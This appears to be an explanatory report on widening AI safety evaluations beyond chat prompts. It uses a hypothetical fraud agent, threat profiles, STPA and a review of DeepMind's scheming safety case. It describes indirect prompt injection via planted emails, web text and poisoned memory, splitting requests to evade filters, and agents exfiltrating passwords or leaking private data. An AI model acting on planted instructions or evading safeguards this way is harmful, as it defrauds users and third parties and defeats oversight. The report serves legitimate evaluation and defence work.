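# Scoping AI Safety Evaluations to Cover Secondary Channels of Harm

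## What secondary channels of harm are

A secondary channel of harm is a way an AI system can contribute to harm other than the one its testers set out to examine. Developers and outside bodies run safety evaluations before, and sometimes after, a release to test how much harm a system could do or help someone else do. In many of these tests, a tester types a dangerous request, the model replies in text, and a person or another model grades the reply. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) describes current evaluations as mostly testing the model by itself, one isolated prompt and response at a time, without the interface or the circumstances in which people will use it.

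Models now also send email, browse the web, run code and operate inside products that other companies sell. A model can send a fraudulent message from an email account or take instructions from a web page it reads. Someone who is refused help in the chat window may get it from another product built on the same model. Testers who only type questions and read answers learn very little about these channels, however carefully they work.

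### The parts of a system, and the route to harm

The *model* is just the trained network, which only turns an input into an output, usually text. The *system* is the model as someone uses it, together with its instructions, tools, memory, permissions and safeguards. People always use a model as part of a system. This is one reason why *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, treats misuse risk as depending on more than the model.

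A *tool* is a piece of software that the model can call on, such as a search engine, a calendar or a program that runs code. The model writes a request in an agreed format, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as further input. Most tools therefore let the system act on the world and also let material from the world into the system. The *scaffold* is the software that runs this loop, which lets the model work in many steps. A model that works in such a loop and chooses its own next step is usually called an *agent*. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), it is conventional wisdom among people who evaluate agents that the choice of scaffold makes a real difference to performance.

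A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour, such as a refusal that the developer trained into the model, a filter on inputs or outputs, or a limit on permissions. *Elicitation* is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They may rewrite the prompts, supply better tools or scaffolding, or fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new data. NIST recommends all of these methods, and asks evaluators to allow for the difference when a real attacker could put in more effort than they did. A harmless-looking result is hard to interpret without knowing about both the safeguards and the elicitation, because the model may lack the ability, a safeguard may have worked, or the testers may not have tried very hard.

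Two more terms describe the route to harm. A *pathway of harm* is the whole sequence from the person who starts it, or the fault in the case of an accident, through the AI system to the loss. In fraud by impersonation, for example, a criminal picks a victim, finds out who the victim's boss is, writes a message in the boss's name, sends it, waits for the payment and moves the money on. A *channel* is the link in the pathway through which the AI system's contribution travels, such as the chat window that produced the message or the email account that sent it. A pathway can run through several channels, and the same channel can serve many pathways. For instance, an email account that sends scams could also leak a customer list.

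NIST uses the narrower term "distribution channel" for ways of getting a model to people. Its examples include published model weights (the numbers that training produces), access through a cloud provider, and a third party's modified version. The wider sense of "channel" covers all of these as well as the email account.

### Why "primary" is a relative word

The *primary channel* is whichever one the evaluators built their test around. This is usually typed questions, because they came first and are easy to test, not because they are inherently the main danger.

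A survey of testing software from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a bank that hires a red team, a group that attacks it to find its weaknesses. If the bank mostly fears cat burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files, because lockpicks would only make the employee suspicious. A team that tries and fails to pick the lock hasn't tested whether an employee could be persuaded to open the vault.

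The same survey compares a general chatbot that might give ordinary users false legal advice with an office assistant that reads and sends company email, and that might obey hidden instructions in a message and send private data to an attacker. For a team testing the office assistant, incoming email is the primary channel and a user's direct request for something harmful is a secondary one. According to CSET, even for that one assistant, a tool that tricks it into leaking data does not fully represent the risk that it destroys digital infrastructure while working for a well-meaning user. Calling a channel "secondary" therefore means only that the evaluators were not looking there, regardless of how likely or bad the harm is.

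### Where the idea came from

Much of the thinking on this subject comes from two works published in 2023. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, starts from an AI system's effects on the world and works backwards to identify what an auditor could check at each step. The step it stresses most is *affordances*, "the environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has available, such as being able to browse the web or run code.

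With that term in hand they split capability into three sets:

- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot whose files sit in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat, though at present it can do nothing.
- Contextual capabilities are what the system can do right now, with the affordances it has. Without an internet connection, browsing is not among them.
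- Reachable capabilities include the contextual ones and add whatever the system could do with further affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. GPT-4, in their example, might fail to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse it can find an online calculator.

The contextual set lies inside the reachable set, which lies inside the absolute set. Adding affordances enlarges the contextual and reachable sets but doesn't change the absolute one. This is the theoretical case for looking at secondary channels, since connecting an unchanged model to an email account lets it do new things that earlier tests did not cover. Sharkey and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to examine every proposed change in affordances, including wider distribution, new tools and scaffolds, and altered guardrails.

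They also distinguished capability from *propensity*, a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another. GPT-3.5 usually declined to write harmful content, but users showed that it could by "jailbreaking" it, or using cleverly worded prompts to get past its refusals. A refusal is therefore evidence of a tendency, not an inability. Tendencies are also harder to establish than capabilities, because one success in any setting proves a capability, while a claim about a tendency requires testing the system in every setting, or at least a representative sample of them.

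Their usage differs from the definitions above only in that they counted prompts and searchable document stores as part of the system, but tools and guardrails as affordances. They were writing about catastrophic risks, so applying their scheme to fraud stretches it, though the definitions don't depend on the size of the harm.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, draws on safety engineering. Engineers in older industries often assessed each component separately and judged the whole system by the sum of those assessments. The paper argues that this approach fails where software and people interact with a great deal of freedom, and it proposes evaluating at three layers instead. For misinformation, the capability layer covers whether a system produces false statements. The human interaction layer covers whether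 people who see those statements believe them, which depends on who the people are and how the application labels its output. The systemic impact layer covers wider effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media.

Evaluators can study one channel at several of these layers, since the layer determines what they measure and the channel is the route along which they measure it. For outgoing email alone, they could ask whether the system sends a scam, whether recipients fall for it, and whether fraud losses rise across a country.

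Weidinger and colleagues collected the evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and three quarters dealt with text output. They found four for audio and none for video, and did not claim that the collection was complete. The count is now three years old, so it describes the field's early state better than its current one.

Their claim that context decides whether a capability does harm has since gained some experimental support, though the evidence comes from varying the user rather than the tools. Kempermann and colleagues collected health and financial advice from three leading models and had another model grade it twice, once without a profile of the person asking and once with one. Answers that scored 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile fell to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable person. The researchers did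 not validate the grading model against human judges at scale, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) extends the argument to agents and treats the need for system-level evaluation as settled. It leaves open whether the field will develop principled ways of doing it.

### One refusal and four kinds of channel

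A hypothetical developer is about to release a single model in four forms: a chat product, a programming interface with tools that other software can call, an agent with access to email and a browser, and a version that a cloud company will sell to its own customers. The harm in this example is large-scale impersonation fraud, in which criminals pose as a bank, an employer or a relative to get money out of many people. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the misuse of AI for scams and fraud as well documented, but notes that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

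In the developer's only test so far, its staff asked the chat product to write scam messages, and the product refused. This is encouraging evidence about how the product responds to open requests, but the test does not cover four kinds of secondary channels.

Some harm comes from what the system does with its tools. In a chat window, the system only produces text, and a human has to find the victims and send the messages. An agent can do those steps too, and research cited in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that chat-style tests may miss misbehaviour that appears in such work. The developer does not know whether the agent would look up the recipients and send the messages if it were given the fraud as a routine errand with a contact list.

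Tools can also expose the system to hidden instructions in what it reads, such as a web page, an attachment or a calendar entry. These instructions may steer the system against its user's wishes, which is known as *indirect prompt injection*. The user can be honest, and the attacker may never have opened an account. Nobody has checked whether a planted email could make the agent send false payment requests from a user's address to their colleagues.

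*Indirect access* means getting harmful help from a model in some way other than openly asking the tested product for it. A person might disguise the request, split it into innocent-looking pieces, or use another version of the model with fewer safeguards. Because the staff asked openly and only in the chat product, they don't know whether a fraudster could get the same messages from the programming interface by calling them payment reminders.

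The last kind is *downstream integration*, in which someone other than the developer builds a model into a product or workflow. The builder writes new instructions, connects other tools and data, and may or may not add safeguards. This kind can overlap with the others. If a shop's assistant runs on the cloud company's version and obeys a planted email, the case involves both downstream integration and indirect prompt injection. The developer cannot infer from the chat product's refusal whether a customer-service product built on the cloud version would refuse to pose as somebody's bank.

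## Listing the pathways by which a system could cause harm

The developer in the fraud example knows that four kinds of secondary channel exist, but its staff need a list of specific pathways before they can write tests. They can build this list by describing the system, identifying pathways with more than one method, and checking the result against past failures elsewhere. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), the leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but no systematic method.

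### Describing the system

Every pathway runs through some part of the system or its surroundings, so analysts who leave a part out of the description will probably leave its pathways off the list. A usable description covers eight things, shown here for the agent with email and browser access:

- *Model version*: the exact version and any later fine-tuning. The copy that the cloud company sells may be older than the one in the agent.
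- *Tools*: each tool, with what it can read and what it can change. The email tool does both.
- *Permissions*: what the agent may do without asking, from which accounts and to which addresses.
- *Memory*: what the agent keeps from one session to the next, and who can put things there.
- *Safeguards*: every trained refusal, filter, approval step and monitor, and which of the four forms has it.
- *Users*: the expected customers, anyone else who could sign up, and the people who receive the agent's messages without having chosen to use it.
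- *Access routes*: every way to reach the model, including resellers and stolen accounts.
- *Surroundings*: the people and checks around the system, such as a bank's payment controls or the staff who read the monitor's alerts.

The developer needs a separate description for each of the system's four forms, because the chat product and the agent share little except the model. Access routes are easy to forget, since other companies control many of them. NIST's draft guideline on misuse lists others who handle a model after its developer, including cloud companies, hosting platforms, firms that adapt the model or build applications on it, and app stores. Staff can go down that list and ask what each could add or remove.

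### A safety case without a system description

A review published in April 2026 illustrates what happens when the description is missing. It examined a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published this one in 2025 about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

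*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's argument as a theory combined with a set of test results. The theory is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it were both as stealthy as the best humans and *situationally aware*, meaning that it knew what it was and where it was running. From the test results, DeepMind concluded that the model lacked at least one of these abilities. If the theory and this conclusion are both correct, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

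The six reviewers came from a taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, from City St George's, University of London, and from SaferAI. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing it. Then they built their own model of the system, brainstormed pathways to harm, weighed the evidence and wrote counter-arguments. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a late draft.

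The reviewers could not tell what system the case covered. The "AI model" in the claim might have been the trained network alone, or the network with a scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The case also did not specify how much the model could do without a human, or how many copies would run. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use inside DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. If it meant all of Google, a single bad change could reach billions of people.

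They had to draw the system themselves to get any further. Their diagram has eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the reviewer who approves the work, the scaffold, the memory, the access controls, the gateway to the tools and the safety monitors. They say DeepMind's evaluations tested only one component, the model at the centre.

Using the diagram, the reviewers found pathways that the theory did not cover. Some begin with an employee's mistake. In one scenario, a safety researcher sets up a test environment with a privileged account and open internet access, and the agent collects passwords and sends them out. In another, a coding assistant changes a configuration file, the automated checks pass, a colleague approves the change, and a cloud service later fails under normal load. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help in these scenarios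 but were not necessary, because the employee had already handed over the access. They also described a slower pathway, in which staff delegate more and more to a well-behaved model until nobody understands the software well enough to notice a fault.

Other pathways require situational awareness and stealth, but the rest of the system could supply part of each. A model can learn much about where it is running from its prompts and stored memory. A scaffold can combine many steps that each look innocent, which has some of the effect of stealth. Testing the model alone would miss these contributions.

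The reviewers also looked for historical counterexamples to the theory's premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when a bad software release sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Nobody needed to hide anything in either case. The reviewers define severe harm as at least $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so Knight Capital does not strictly qualify. But one counterexample is enough to refute a premise that broad, and CrowdStrike seems to be one. Neither case involved an AI model, so they don't show how likely one is to cause similar harm.

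How serious the gaps are depends on what DeepMind wanted the case for. The reviewers held it to the standard for a deployment decision but could not establish that it had informed one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that it had, but DeepMind's later safety framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. A research paper about scheming need not cover a badly configured test environment, and most of the text covers only harm by scheming. But the main claim was much wider: the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording deliberately, on the assumption that human oversight would stop harm by other means. On that reading, the pathways they found do count against the claim.

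The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit, wrote that its shortcomings reflect the state of the field, and thanked DeepMind for publishing it, which made their review possible. They brainstormed their own pathways and rated many of them only low or moderate in plausibility. Still, in four person-months of outside work they found whole classes of pathway, most of which follow almost directly from listing the tools, people and permissions around the model.

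### Threat profiles

With the system described, the developer can start on pathways that someone would begin on purpose. NIST recommends writing *threat profiles* for these, before training if possible, with four parts:

1. the actor or actors who might misuse the model;
2. the chain of tasks they must complete to cause the harm;
3. how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task;
4. the harm that would result.

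In the fraud example, the actor could be a group of three people with a leaked list of office workers. They would need to carry out the steps of the impersonation fraud described earlier, from picking a victim to moving the money on, and answer anyone who has doubts. The model could help with the research, the writing and the answers. As an agent, it could also send the messages. It would be little help in opening bank accounts, and the group may already have people for that.

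The third part covers channels. For each task the model is relevant to, staff can ask which of the four forms could do it and what the group would have to get past. The developer's staff tested only one task in one form when they asked the chat product for scam messages.

One capability usually needs more than one profile. NIST's example is the automated discovery of software flaws, which a criminal gang and a nation state might use quite differently. In the fraud case, someone who impersonates a pensioner's grandson to steal money has different needs from the group with the leaked list. Whoever writes a planted email also needs a profile, since that person never uses the product.

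The main limitation of this method, as NIST acknowledges, is that the guideline covers deliberate misuse but not accidents. A developer who uses nothing else will therefore list only pathways that start with someone deliberately misusing the system. NIST also asks developers to record how they decided that their profiles had adequate coverage, but it offers no test of adequacy beyond a recommendation to look for gaps using real data, case studies and expert opinion.

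The document's recommendations were also voluntary, and it appears to have remained a draft. NIST published this second version in January 2025 and closed the comment period on 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an undated entry in a public tracker of regulation, lists it as in consultation and records no event after that closing date.

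### Working from a decision to a threshold

Threat profiles tend to multiply, and a developer can't build a test for every task in every profile. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, propose a sequence that starts from the decision an evaluation has to inform and becomes more specific at each step. They illustrate it with cybersecurity:

1. *Decision.* Someone must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. Experts will interpret the results, and the decision covers one jurisdiction for the next year.
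2. *Threat model.* This is a broad category of danger. Here, AI might enable software developers without security training to attack critical infrastructure, and the decision-maker is worried only about insiders.
3. *Risk scenario.* This adds particulars such as targets and time-frames. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, nobody needs to write a nuclear scenario.
4. *Critical capability.* This is an ability that would make a real difference to the attacker, because it removes a bottleneck, handles the hardest part of the work or allows a large increase in scale. An insider can already program and knows the infrastructure, so help with those things is not critical. Moving from one machine to another inside the network, while still able to run malicious code, is.
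5. *Threshold.* This is the level at which the capability becomes dangerous. In the example, the system would have to produce code that moves through the network with a high chance of escaping standard security software.

A threshold should be easy to measure, closely tied to the threat, and clear enough that experts can agree on whether a result crosses it. Gekker and colleagues want any arguments about this to happen during test design, because a dispute over a finished result does much more damage.

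To apply the sequence to the fraud example, suppose the decision is whether to release the agent, and the threat model is that small groups could commit impersonation fraud on the scale of large ones. In the risk scenario, the three people work through 20,000 names in a month. Writing a plausible message is probably not a critical capability, because most fraudsters can already write or copy one. Carrying on thousands of separate conversations with doubtful victims could be, since it would let three people do the work of hundreds. The threshold might then be the number of such conversations that the agent can take as far as a payment request without human help. On this analysis, the developer's only test measured a capability that hardly matters, and the more important pathway runs through the agent's email account and memory.

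Each step excludes some pathways, however. In the cybersecurity example, once the decision-maker chooses to focus on insiders, the later steps leave out outside attackers. That may be right for the decision at hand, but someone should record what was excluded and why. Gekker and colleagues accept that listing every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and recommend refining the models as the work goes on. They wrote as practitioners at the security company Pattern Labs, and they leave experimental validation of their advice to future work.

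### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Neither of these methods helps much when nobody intends harm. For such cases, safety engineers in industries such as aviation and car-making use *systems-theoretic process analysis*, or STPA. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it through accidents in which no part failed. On the coast of Washington State, a car rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device therefore disabled cars travelling by ferry, and the ferry system came to a standstill while staff found enough tow trucks to clear the decks. The device and the ferries had worked as designed, so an engineer looking for broken parts would have found none.

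STPA therefore treats safety as a control problem. The analyst asks who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back. The method has four steps.

A *loss* is anything the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable, such as injury, lost money or a leak of private information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards. They also warn against describing a hazard by naming components or by using the word "unsafe", which only restates the problem. For the agent, one hazard is that the system sends a payment request that the named sender did not authorise. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that the system must not send such a request.

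The analyst next draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers and what they control, with commands going one way and feedback the other. In the example, the developer sets the agent's permissions, the user gives it tasks and approvals, the agent commands the email tool and the browser, and a monitor can suspend the account. Tool results return to the agent, and alerts go to the developer's staff. The diagram may already reveal a gap. In this one, no arrow runs from the person who receives a false payment request back to the developer, so that person has no way to report it.

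**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways each command in the diagram could cause a hazard, following Mylius's account of the method. The table applies them to one command in the fraud example, the agent's request that the user approve an email asking for payment.

| How the command could be unsafe | The agent's request for approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent sends the email without asking. |
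| Giving it causes the hazard | The agent asks, but its summary leaves out that the account number has changed, and the user approves. |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent asks after it has sent the email. |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent treats one approval as covering every later payment request that day. |

**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analyst asks why each of these might happen. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) lists causes that include software, human confusion, design errors, flawed assumptions and missing requirements. The summary might omit the account number because someone told the agent to keep summaries short. A correct command can also be carried out wrongly, for instance if the user approves one draft and the email tool sends another. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a set of slides on Leveson's work,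 says a common cause of accidents is that the controller, whether a person or software, has a wrong model of what it controls. For example, a user who believes that the agent always asks before sending an email will not check the sent folder.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapted the method to a small agent that can list calendar events, change them and send email. They identified the people affected and what each of them values, then turned those values into losses. For example, a user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. They then looked for behaviour that could cause these losses. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, naming the appointment as the reason. This leak happens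 without an attacker or a faulty tool, while the agent is doing the job it was designed for.

They also wrote a simplified version of the agent in a formal language and had software search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without any rules, the search soon found sequences that put private data into an outside email. After they added their rules, it found none, and harmless sequences remained possible. Such a search can turn up routes that people would overlook, but it works on a model of an agent and only finds breaches of conditions that someone thought to write down.

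The evidence that STPA is better than older methods is weaker than its advocates suggest. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, using fewer resources. But they teach the method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for the comparisons. Mylius applied STPA to an internal AI research agent and found causes missing from a published safety case for the same scenario, but that safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive. He does not claim that only STPA could have found them. He also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging about the effort STPA requires, though the incidents concerned service reliability, not harm from AI.

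A full analysis produces several unsafe actions for each command, and the work is slow. Mylius suggests that language models could do part of it, because the method breaks the job into small tasks that a person can check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools of this type and finds that such a tool could fail to log a call to the model, attribute two results to different model versions without telling anyone, or email a report with unresolved errors. Someone could also tamper with the description of the system and so steer the whole analysis, which is a good reason to have a person check the description first.

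### Incidents and catalogues

All three methods rely on what analysts can imagine, so records of real incidents are a useful corrective. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, the code-sharing site, in which planted instructions made an agent read files from a private repository and then publish their contents. Coding agents routinely read files and publish changes, so a team that went through the tools one at a time would probably have missed the danger of combining them. Given this case, the fraud team should ask which of its agent's tools can read private material and which can send it somewhere else.

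Incidents can also prove a list wrong. If analysts have concluded that a harm requires a skilled attacker, one case without such an attacker is enough to reopen the question, as CrowdStrike did for DeepMind's premise. But incident records contain only what someone noticed and reported. Systematic data on AI-assisted fraud are poor, and there will be none for a tool released last month.

Catalogues of attack techniques fill some of that gap. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, organises known techniques against AI systems by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, and includes case studies. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten risks for agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools and poisoned memory. For each entry, staff can check whether their system has the part that the attack needs. The memory entry is worth checking here because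 the developer's agent keeps notes between sessions, and none of the profiles so far includes an attacker who writes to those notes.

Security specialists compiled both catalogues, which therefore cover attacks better than honest mistakes. The entries are also general. An entry on poisoned memory, for example, describes the technique, but the team still has to work out who would lose money, and how, if somebody used it on this agent.

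### Twelve pathways for impersonation fraud

The table below merges the results for the developer's four forms. The developer has already tested only pathway 1. The last column gives the most direct method for finding each pathway, although a careful team could find several of them in more than one way. The numbers are only labels, since ranking the pathways is a separate job.

| No. | Pathway | Channel | Kind of channel | Found through |
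|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A fraudster openly asks for scam messages and sends them to victims. | Chat window | Primary | The existing test |
| 2 | A fraudster gives the agent a contact list and presents the fraud as a routine errand. The agent looks people up and writes to them. | Browser and outgoing email | Tools | Threat profile |
| 3 | The agent answers thousands of doubtful victims for a small group, and keeps track of each conversation. | Outgoing email and memory | Tools | Decision-to-threshold sequence |
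| 4 | A planted email makes an honest user's agent send false payment requests to colleagues. | Incoming email | Indirect prompt injection | Threat profile of an outsider |
| 5 | Hidden text on a web page makes the agent forward private correspondence to an attacker, who then imitates a real supplier. | Browser and outgoing email | Indirect prompt injection | The GitHub incident |
| 6 | An attachment plants a false note about a supplier's bank details in the agent's memory. The agent uses it weeks later. | Memory | Indirect prompt injection | OWASP's list |
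| 7 | A fraudster obtains the messages in innocent-looking pieces by calling them payment reminders. | Programming interface | Indirect access | Threat profile |
| 8 | The chat product refuses a fraudster, who goes to the cloud company's version because it lacks the same filters. | Cloud access | Indirect access | System description |
| 9 | A fraudster builds a fake bank helpline on the cloud version and directs victims to it. | Product built on the model | Downstream integration | NIST's list of other actors |
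| 10 | A shop's assistant gives a caller another customer's order details before checking who is calling. The caller uses them to pose as the shop. | Product built on the model | Downstream integration | STPA (wrong order) |
| 11 | A forged invoice contains a new account number. The agent's summary leaves this out, and the user approves a payment request to the finance department. | Approval step and outgoing email | Tools | STPA (command causes the hazard) |
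| 12 | While moving a meeting, the agent tells outsiders when the director will be travelling. One of them poses as the director that week. | Calendar and outgoing email | Tools | STPA (no attacker inside the system) |

Pathways 10 and 12 would be hard to find from a threat profile alone, because the system makes an unintended error and the fraudster only takes advantage of it. Finding pathway 8 only required listing which safeguards each of the four forms has.

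### Signs that a list is too short

Nobody can prove that such a list is complete, but some checks can reveal omissions. The most useful is to have a second team make a list from the same system description without seeing the first. Barrett and colleagues recommend this to anyone reviewing a developer's safety case. They also had their own members work alone before each discussion, so that nobody's first idea would steer the others.

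If the second team finds many new pathways, both teams have probably missed others. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in a forest from two rounds of trapping, and their simplest formula can give a rough estimate of the total number of pathways too. If one team finds *a* pathways, the other finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*. Suppose the first team found the twelve pathways in the table and the second finds ten. If eight match, the estimate is 15, and the teams have found 14 between them. If only four match, the estimate is 30 and the teams have found 18, which suggests that about 12 are still missing.

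The formula assumes that the teams are independent and that every pathway is equally easy to find, but neither is true in practice. Two teams with the same training will both find the obvious pathways and miss the strange ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to continue, while a low one is only mildly reassuring. A second team with a different background helps. For the fraud list, someone who has handled complaints in a bank's fraud department would probably add more than another machine-learning engineer.

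Analysts can find some gaps without a second team. If a tool or a group of users appears in the system description but in no pathway, either it is harmless or nobody has thought about it, and the analysts should be able to say which. If every pathway begins with a malicious person, the list has left out accidents. Analysts should also be able to explain any empty cell in an STPA table. When a newly reported incident fits none of the rows, at least one row is missing, and probably others like it.

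Barrett and colleagues also used a check that takes almost no effort. At the end of the project, they went back to the doubts that each member had written down after first reading the case. The review covered most of them but left out a few significant ones, including the point that a model doesn't need stealth if the monitoring is ineffective.

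## Deciding which channels to test and what to do about the rest

The developer now has twelve pathways and can't test them all, so its staff have to choose which to test and decide what to do about the rest. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary European code for the most advanced models, suggests at least 20 business days to design, run and analyse most evaluations. At that pace, one team would need 240 working days, or about a year, to work through all twelve pathways.

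### Criteria for putting a channel in scope

The first things to consider about a channel are the severity and likelihood of the harm. Severity covers how many people suffer, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A leaked customer list, for example, can't be recalled the way a bank can sometimes recall a payment. Likelihood depends on who would want to use the channel and how hard it would be for them, which the threat profiles should already describe. Multiplying the loss by its probability gives an expected loss, which is good enough for most fraud. It works badly for disasters, because the probability of something that has never happened is mostly guesswork, and a slightly lower guess can remove a terrible outcome from the list. A channel that could get many people killed should probably stay in scope on severity alone.

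The next criterion is what the model adds to the means that people already have. Fraudsters had templates and search engines long before they had chatbots. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring the difference as a ratio:

*U* = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

In a hypothetical example, if a small gang can keep 40 conversations with victims going without the agent and 200 with it, *U* is 5. If people can't do the task at all without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has turned a harmless person into a threat. They recommend testing at least three conditions: people with their usual tools, the model alone, and people with the model. Testing the model alone is especially useful for agents because it shows whether the human contributes anything.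 They also warn that *U* depends heavily on tools, scaffolding, computing time and fine-tuning, so a low ratio for the chat product is little evidence about the agent.

The answer also depends on what counts as "existing means". In Vaccaro and colleagues' design, the comparison group has no AI help. *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, compares a new model with existing models as well as with other technology. If a rival's agent can already keep 200 conversations going, the developer's agent is a fivefold increase over people without AI but no increase over the rival's agent. The comparison with existing models better shows whether this one release makes things worse. But once one company has released a dangerous agent, every later company can truthfully claim to add nothing, so it is safer to report both figures.

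A channel should also be reasonably foreseeable, but it needn't be intended. The European code has a workable test for integrations. An integration counts if the developer has planned or considered it, or knows that people already use similar models that way and can't rule out the same use of its own model. The fake bank helpline in pathway 9 passes easily, because companies routinely build customer-service products on these models. Testing can wait for a channel that depends on a tool nobody has proposed building.

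Before designing a test, staff can also check whether its result could change their decision by writing down what they would do after a good result and after a bad one. If the two answers are the same, the test won't help with that decision. In pathway 11, for example, the developer can make the software display the account number that the agent's summary leaves out, which would be wise whatever a test found.

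The cost of testing a channel includes staff time, computing, test accounts and the precautions that keep the test from hurting outsiders. Two channels may share a set-up, which makes the second much cheaper to test. A high cost is a reason to look for another way to deal with a severe channel, not to ignore it.

### Five ways to deal with a channel

The developer can test a channel directly, cover it with a harder test, block it, monitor it after release, or openly accept the risk. Only the first two options produce evidence about the channel before release.

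A direct test is justified when the channel does well on the criteria above, especially when nobody can predict the result. The agent's response to planted emails is a good candidate, since the developer might release the agent, delay it or take away its email account depending on the result.

Staff can cover a channel with a harder test by testing a configuration that gives an attacker every advantage and arguing that the ordinary one can't be worse. This can save a lot of work, but it requires an argument that the harder test is harder in every way that matters. Evaluators disagree about how often such an argument succeeds.

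Blocking means removing the affordance, so that the pathway no longer exists. For example, the developer could close pathway 6 by preventing the agent from saving to memory anything it reads in an attachment. Blocking suits dangerous channels that users would hardly miss. The block has to be in software that the model can't override, because the model might not follow an instruction not to save such notes. Somebody still has to check that the block works, but that usually takes much less work than measuring how often the model misbehaves without it.

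Release with monitoring is reasonable when harm would show up quickly, early cases would be small, and someone can stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catching misuse afterwards is much easier than getting a model to refuse it, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account while the model has to judge each request as it comes. They also noted that developers had published little evidence of how well their monitoring worked. For pathway 9, the cloud company may hold the logs, so the developer would need its cooperation to monitor use. Monitoring also does little for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back.

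Accepting a risk openly means that a named person decides to live with it, knowing the estimate and the reasons. This is appropriate for small risks that would be expensive to reduce. The main difference from leaving a channel out by accident is that people can challenge the decision and include the accepted risk in a total.

### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, although the European Commission is reviewing that threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

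The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice turns those broad duties into specific commitments. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signing is voluntary and that companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The chapter applies to few companies. The experts who led the drafting say they assumed about 5 to 15 providers, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

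The chapter applies to models, not systems, but signatories accept that a risk assessment should also consider, where reasonably possible, the system's architecture, other software the model may be built into, and the computing power available when people use the model.

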